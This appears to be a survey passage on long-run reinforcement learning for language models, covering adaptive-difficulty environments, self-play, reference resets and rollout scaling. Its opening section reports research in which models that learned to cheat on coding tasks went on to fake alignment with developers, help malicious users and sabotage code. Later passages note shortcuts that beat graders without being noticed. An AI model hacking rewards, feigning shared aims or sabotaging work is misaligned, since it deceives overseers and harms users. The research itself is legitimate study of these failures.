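A model that learns a shortcut to reward can learn other behavior along with it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra training documents or prompts, and then trained it in programming environments used in Anthropic's production training.

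The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

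Three mitigations worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the last of these, called *inoculation prompting*, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

The shortcut earns just as much reward under inoculation prompting, so high reward alone can't explain the wider misbehavior. The misbehavior must also have depended on what the model learned about the kind of behavior it was engaging in. The brake and trap arguments are about how strongly reward reinforces the shortcut, so they can't be used to predict what else the model learns along with it.

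The study shows that this spread can happen in realistic environments, but not how often it does, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where those exploits would work. In 2026, Wu and Tang studied much smaller models that found their shortcut without such help. They measured activity along a direction for deception as well as the one for shortcuts. The shortcut score separated cheating rollouts from the others almost perfectly, while the deception score rose only modestly and overlapped heavily between the two groups. They didn't test whether the models misbehaved elsewhere, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's.

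### Why published cases are a biased sample

Researchers write up shortcuts that surprise them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes from work by more than 100 researchers, and 16 of the 26 had not been formally documented before. They say such stories mostly circulate informally. They also chose the cases because they were interesting, and nobody knows how many similar runs produced no shortcut. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise treat reported exploits by leading models as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common the behavior is.

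In testbeds, researchers often create the loophole on purpose, which makes shortcuts look more common than they are in ordinary training. But case reports undercount shortcuts, because people can only report the ones they notice. A sudden drop in output length exposed the screen-navigation agent's shortcut, and an agent that cheated on a tenth of its tasks with outputs of normal length could easily have gone unnoticed.

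Case reports also tend to end too early to show what happens after a shortcut takes over, because researchers usually fix the environment and start again once they discover the shortcut. To find out, they could save copies of an agent at several points after its shortcut begins to work every time, close the loophole, and measure how long each copy takes to relearn the task. If saturation mainly slows or stops further learning, later copies should recover about as quickly as earlier ones. Later copies should take longer if the weights keep drifting or the agent's last genuine attempts at the task keep disappearing.

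## Reports from long training runs: keeping the reward informative

A model eventually learns all it can from a fixed set of problems. Dynamic sampling skips the problems it has mastered, and failure prefixes make some of them useful again, but neither method adds new problems. Teams that want to train for thousands of steps have tried generating harder problems, updating the reference model, drawing far more rollouts, and training on one subject after another.

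### Problems that get harder as the model improves

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 programs, which they call environments. Each one generates an endless supply of one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or filling in a Sudoku, and checks the answers. Each has a difficulty level that starts at 0. In the sorting environment, a list at level d has about 3 × 1.1^d numbers, so level 0 has three numbers and level 20 has about 20.

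The trainer draws problems from a window of at most four neighboring levels and moves the window by a simple rule:

1. Count the model's attempts at the highest level in the window, and how many are correct, until the count covers about eight problems.
2. If at least 90% are correct, add the next level and drop the lowest one if the window has grown past four.
3. Set both counts back to zero and start again.

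Suppose the window for sorting covers levels 9 to 12, with lists of about seven to nine numbers, and the trainer draws 16 rollouts per problem. If the model gets 118 of 128 attempts at level 12 right (92%), the window moves to levels 10 to 13. If it gets only 112 right (87.5%), the window stays put.

The threshold is easier to pass than it looks, because the trainer repeats the check. A model with a true success rate of 85% would pass about one check in 23 by luck, even if every attempt were independent. The rule also never lowers the difficulty, even if the model later forgets how to sort.

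Zeng and colleagues compared this moving window with fixed ranges of difficulty. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on levels 0 and 1, the share of problems with unequal rewards eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. A range from 0 to 100 avoided that but wasted most of the attempts on problems that were too hard. A sorting problem at level 100, for example, has about 41,000 numbers. The moving window kept the largest share of problems with unequal rewards.

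In a larger test with 256 environments, the moving windows had reached top difficulty levels between 0 and 12 after 400 steps. Training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results for all four models. Much of that range was too hard, so the test mainly shows that each environment needs its own range, and is weaker evidence on whether the range has to move during training.

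The test closest to reward saturation started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had already trained until its scores leveled off. Training it on the 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing to train it on the original problems for 3,600 GPU hours raised the average by 0.49 points. The two runs differed in both their problems and how they set the difficulty, so new kinds of problems may account for much of the larger gain. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues found that training on more environments improved scores on 50 unseen ones, even though a single environment can already generate unlimited problems.

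Raising the difficulty doesn't help if the model has found a loophole in the checker that works at every level. Every attempt still passes and gets the same reward, so the difficulty keeps rising. That rise could at least serve as a warning, since a model that suddenly appears to sort lists of 1,000 numbers has probably found a loophole rather than a sorting method.

A later rule can move in both directions. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models on design tasks, updates the difficulty d of each environment by

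$$d_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(d_t + \beta(\mathrm{acc}_t - \tau),\ 0,\ D\bigr)$$

Here acc is the success rate, τ is the target, D is the highest level available, and β is the speed of adjustment, not the strength of a KL penalty. With β = 2 and τ = 0.5, for example, a success rate of 80% raises the difficulty by 0.6 and a rate of 30% lowers it by 0.4. This keeps success near 50%, where a pass/fail reward varies most. The trainer also pauses an environment for a while if its difficulty stops rising, if every attempt fails for five steps, or if it stays at the top level for five steps. Unlike the sorting environment, these environments have a top level that the model can master.

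### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for people to write the environments by having one model both propose problems and solve them. Each problem asks the model to predict a short program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the code, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

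The proposer earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise it earns one minus the solver's success rate, so a problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875 and a problem solved in seven earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe problems of moderate difficulty as the best rewarded, but the formula favors harder ones. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

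$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems to earn the same reward.

Without using outside problems, the method raised the average scores of three Qwen coding models by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, with the largest gain in the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, then examined the two smaller sizes and confirmed that the proposed problems became harder over time. But entropy still collapsed, and the original model still did better than the trained one when each had many attempts, although that difference was not statistically significant. A steady supply of suitable problems evidently doesn't keep a policy varied. Entropy stayed higher when they froze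 the proposer and trained only the solver.

They also tried rewarding the proposer most for problems the solver got right 50% of the time, which should give the solver the strongest signal. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, so a good success rate is apparently not enough to make a problem worth learning from.

One reason could be repetition. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, another self-play method, which typically stopped improving or got worse after three rounds. R-Zero penalizes questions for sharing wording with others in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, yet the questions increasingly repeated ones from earlier rounds and needed the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can come back as one about cars and wheels.

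Their remedy keeps a memory of past questions. It translates each question into a short program and penalizes new questions whose programs resemble old ones. The solver also revisits some earlier questions. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.6% |
| R-Zero | 49.1% |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7% |
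| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6% |

Each round gives the solver only 15 training steps, so five rounds total 75. That is enough to show that R-Zero's early plateau was avoidable, but not that self-play can continue for thousands of steps. R-Zero also treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so wrong answer keys could have contributed to its decline. Li and colleagues kept those answer keys and still got further, which suggests that repetition was at least part of the problem. Absolute Zero checks its answers with Python, so R-Zero's plateau doesn't show that Absolute Zero would stall at the same point.

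Outside text could also supply variety. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, a method in which the model writes its questions from passages retrieved from a collection of documents.

### Moving the reference model

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) kept a fixed collection of about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, and changed the reference model instead. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Up RL* that the KL penalty can come to dominate the objective in a long training run, leaving little room for further improvement. The penalty usually has more influence on training as the policy moves away from the reference, while the reward has less as the model masters more problems.

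Their solution was a *hard reset*, in which they copied the current policy into the reference model, bringing the penalty to zero, and cleared the optimizer's running averages. They left the policy's weights unchanged, unlike in the experiments that reset parts of small networks to restore plasticity.

The full training took about 16,000 GPU hours and eight successive runs. The trained model scored about 15 points higher than the original 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics, 14 points higher in programming and 55 points higher in logic puzzles. The logic figure is inflated because the original model often put its answers in the wrong format.

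The best evidence for the reset comes from the first two runs. The score on a programming benchmark dropped sharply when the team extended the first run without a reset, but validation scores kept improving after they reset and continued with the same settings. Later resets are harder to judge because the team also added data, penalized answers that never ended, or doubled the number of rollouts. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a version that resets the reference every 200 to 500 steps but does not clear the optimizer. Clearing the optimizer may therefore be unnecessary, though nobody has published a direct comparison of the two kinds of reset in these runs.

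Resetting the reference lets the policy move further, but it also makes lost variety harder to recover. In the earlier example with two primes, a penalty toward the starting policy pulls the odds of 23 over 29 back toward 4 to 1. If the trainer resets the reference after the odds have reached 30 to 1, the penalty holds them near 30 to 1.

Resets did not prevent a plateau. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the average mathematics score rose from 60.1 to 61.7. Another 535 steps added only 0.3 points, and scores on logic puzzles rose and then fell back. Zeng and colleagues ran their own benchmarks and also measured a small gain after continued training, which is a useful outside check.

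### Drawing 512 rollouts instead of 16

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from the same model at step 3,000 but drew 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. A larger group is more likely to include a rare outcome, whether that is a success on a hard problem or a failure on an easy one. The chance of seeing such an outcome at least once follows the same formula as pass@k:

| Probability of the rare outcome | Seen in 16 rollouts | Seen in 512 rollouts |
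|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

A problem with a 99.9% success rate would therefore produce an update in about two of every five tries, instead of fewer than one in 60.

This doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to find rare outcomes, since 32 groups of 16 on the same problem would find just as many as one group of 512. The team also reports that the share of samples kept by dynamic sampling rose from 41% to 62%, but this measure counts all 512 samples as useful even in a group with 511 successes and one failure. After subtracting the average, that failure gets an advantage of almost −1 and each success gets only +0.002, so nearly all the information is in the failed rollout.

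Liu and colleagues give a different theoretical reason for large groups. They consider a single choice of token and ask how one update changes the total probability of all the correct tokens. Reinforcing the correct tokens in the sample and penalizing the wrong ones both raise that total. Tokens missing from the sample can push it either way, and the size of this effect depends on their squared probabilities. A token with probability p contributes, on average,

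$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

For a token with a 1% probability, this is about 146 times smaller with 512 samples than with 16, so the update is more likely to help.

They also claim that every correct token gains probability if the group is large enough, but that can't be true in general. The calculation with two primes used exact averages, equivalent to an unlimited number of rollouts, and the probability of 29 still fell from 10% to 3.2%. Their supporting simulation started nearly all the correct tokens at the same probability, so none had the head start that causes this drift.

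The team trained both versions on 64 GPUs. The table combines the paper's results with a longer run from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*:

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 steps | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
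| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 419 steps | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

With 512 rollouts, the model kept improving well past the point where the run with 16 rollouts had stalled. But the 16-rollout run ended at 134 hours, so the last row has no comparison. After about 140 hours, the average difference over more than 10,000 test problems was only a third of a percentage point. The difference was statistically significant, but the significance test measures uncertainty across test problems, not how much results would vary if the training were repeated.

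Other settings changed along with the group size. The wider version used 128 problems per step instead of 512 and a learning rate almost three times as high. It also generated samples about twice as fast on the same hardware, which is a practical advantage but unrelated to exploration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two group sizes.

Training on new problems may get a model past the plateau with less compute than making more attempts at the old ones. The first BroRL checkpoint took about 6,300 GPU hours and gained 0.9 points in mathematics, 1.3 in programming and 1.4 in logic puzzles. Training the same starting model on the generated environments took 1,100 GPU hours and gained 3.37 points. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, and all the results come from one small model.

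### One subject after another

A trainer can also move to a new subject where the rewards still vary. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in five stages: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They chose this design mostly for practical reasons. For example, checking a mathematics answer is much faster than running a program, and separate stages let them tune the settings for each subject.

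These are the 8-billion-parameter model's net gains over all five stages:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After all stages |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 21.2 | 40.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 26.1 | 37.2 |

The team reports that later stages "rarely degrade" earlier results and sometimes improve them. The net gains are consistent with this, since the chat score stayed far above its starting point after four more stages. But some forgetting is still possible, because a score can rise sharply during the stage that targets it and later lose part of that gain.

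Wang and colleagues attribute the result to reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting. One plausible reason for this resistance is that the model trains on its own outputs, so training mostly changes how often it does things it already does, whereas imitation can pull it toward text it would never have written. The subjects also overlap. In the group's previous project, training on mathematics improved programming scores, and later training on programming left mathematics scores intact.

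The order of the stages probably matters too. Preference training came first here, which avoids the reasoning rigidity that Cai and colleagues saw when they trained a model on mathematics before chat. But in their experiment, training on mathematics after chat caused considerable forgetting. The two projects used different models, data and rewards, and neither tested all the orders needed to explain the disagreement. Training in five stages also only delays saturation until the last subject no longer provides an informative reward.

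### What to watch during a run

The ProRL team decided when to reset by watching validation scores and the distance from the reference model. Verma's *What Broke & Why* is a guide to this kind of monitoring, organized by symptom. If reward rises while test scores fall, for example, Verma recommends examining each part of the reward and auditing the model's behavior.

The book's search agent shows why one graph is not enough. Its entropy collapsed at step 30 in one version and exploded in the next two. Raising the upper clipping limit did not solve the problem. Clip-Cov worked better, with swings in entropy that shrank over time. These are one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, so they are more useful for recognizing failures than for estimating how common such failures are.

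The share of zero-variance groups is also easy to log. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of prompts gave unequal rewards in its tool-calling runs. Through most of training, a prompt whose attempts were all correct had a probability above 80% of staying that way in the next pass for single-turn tasks, and above 90% for longer ones, so skipping such prompts for a pass or two is fairly safe. All-wrong groups are a worse sign. When Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO at several checkpoints, the share of all-wrong problems had a correlation of −0.86 with relative test score.

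| Signal | Failure it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all-correct and all-wrong groups | Updates shrink because rewards tie | Whether the model has mastered the task or found a shortcut |
| Policy entropy | Outputs become too uniform or turn into noise | Varied reasoning that ignores the question |
| How much the reasoning depends on the task | The model reuses stock reasoning everywhere | Reasoning that fits the task but is wrong |
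| Held-out score on the true task | Training reward rises without real improvement | Loss of rare solutions, unless the test includes pass@k |
| Similarity of new problems to old ones | A self-made curriculum repeats itself | New problems that are varied but useless or have wrong answers |

The table omits average reward because adaptive difficulty makes it nearly useless as a measure of progress. A rule that aims for 50% success keeps the average near 50% whether the model is learning quickly or not at all. It is better to track the difficulty level, together with performance on a held-out test of fixed difficulty.

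That test also has to be large enough. Verma reports that the ranking in one comparison changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 questions and 2 points with 500. Most of the late gains from ProRL and BroRL were smaller than 2 points.

The signals are most useful together. If nearly all groups are correct and the held-out score has risen with the reward, it makes sense to move to harder problems. If the held-out score has stalled, someone should first read the rollouts and check the grader, because a shortcut may work just as well on harder problems.
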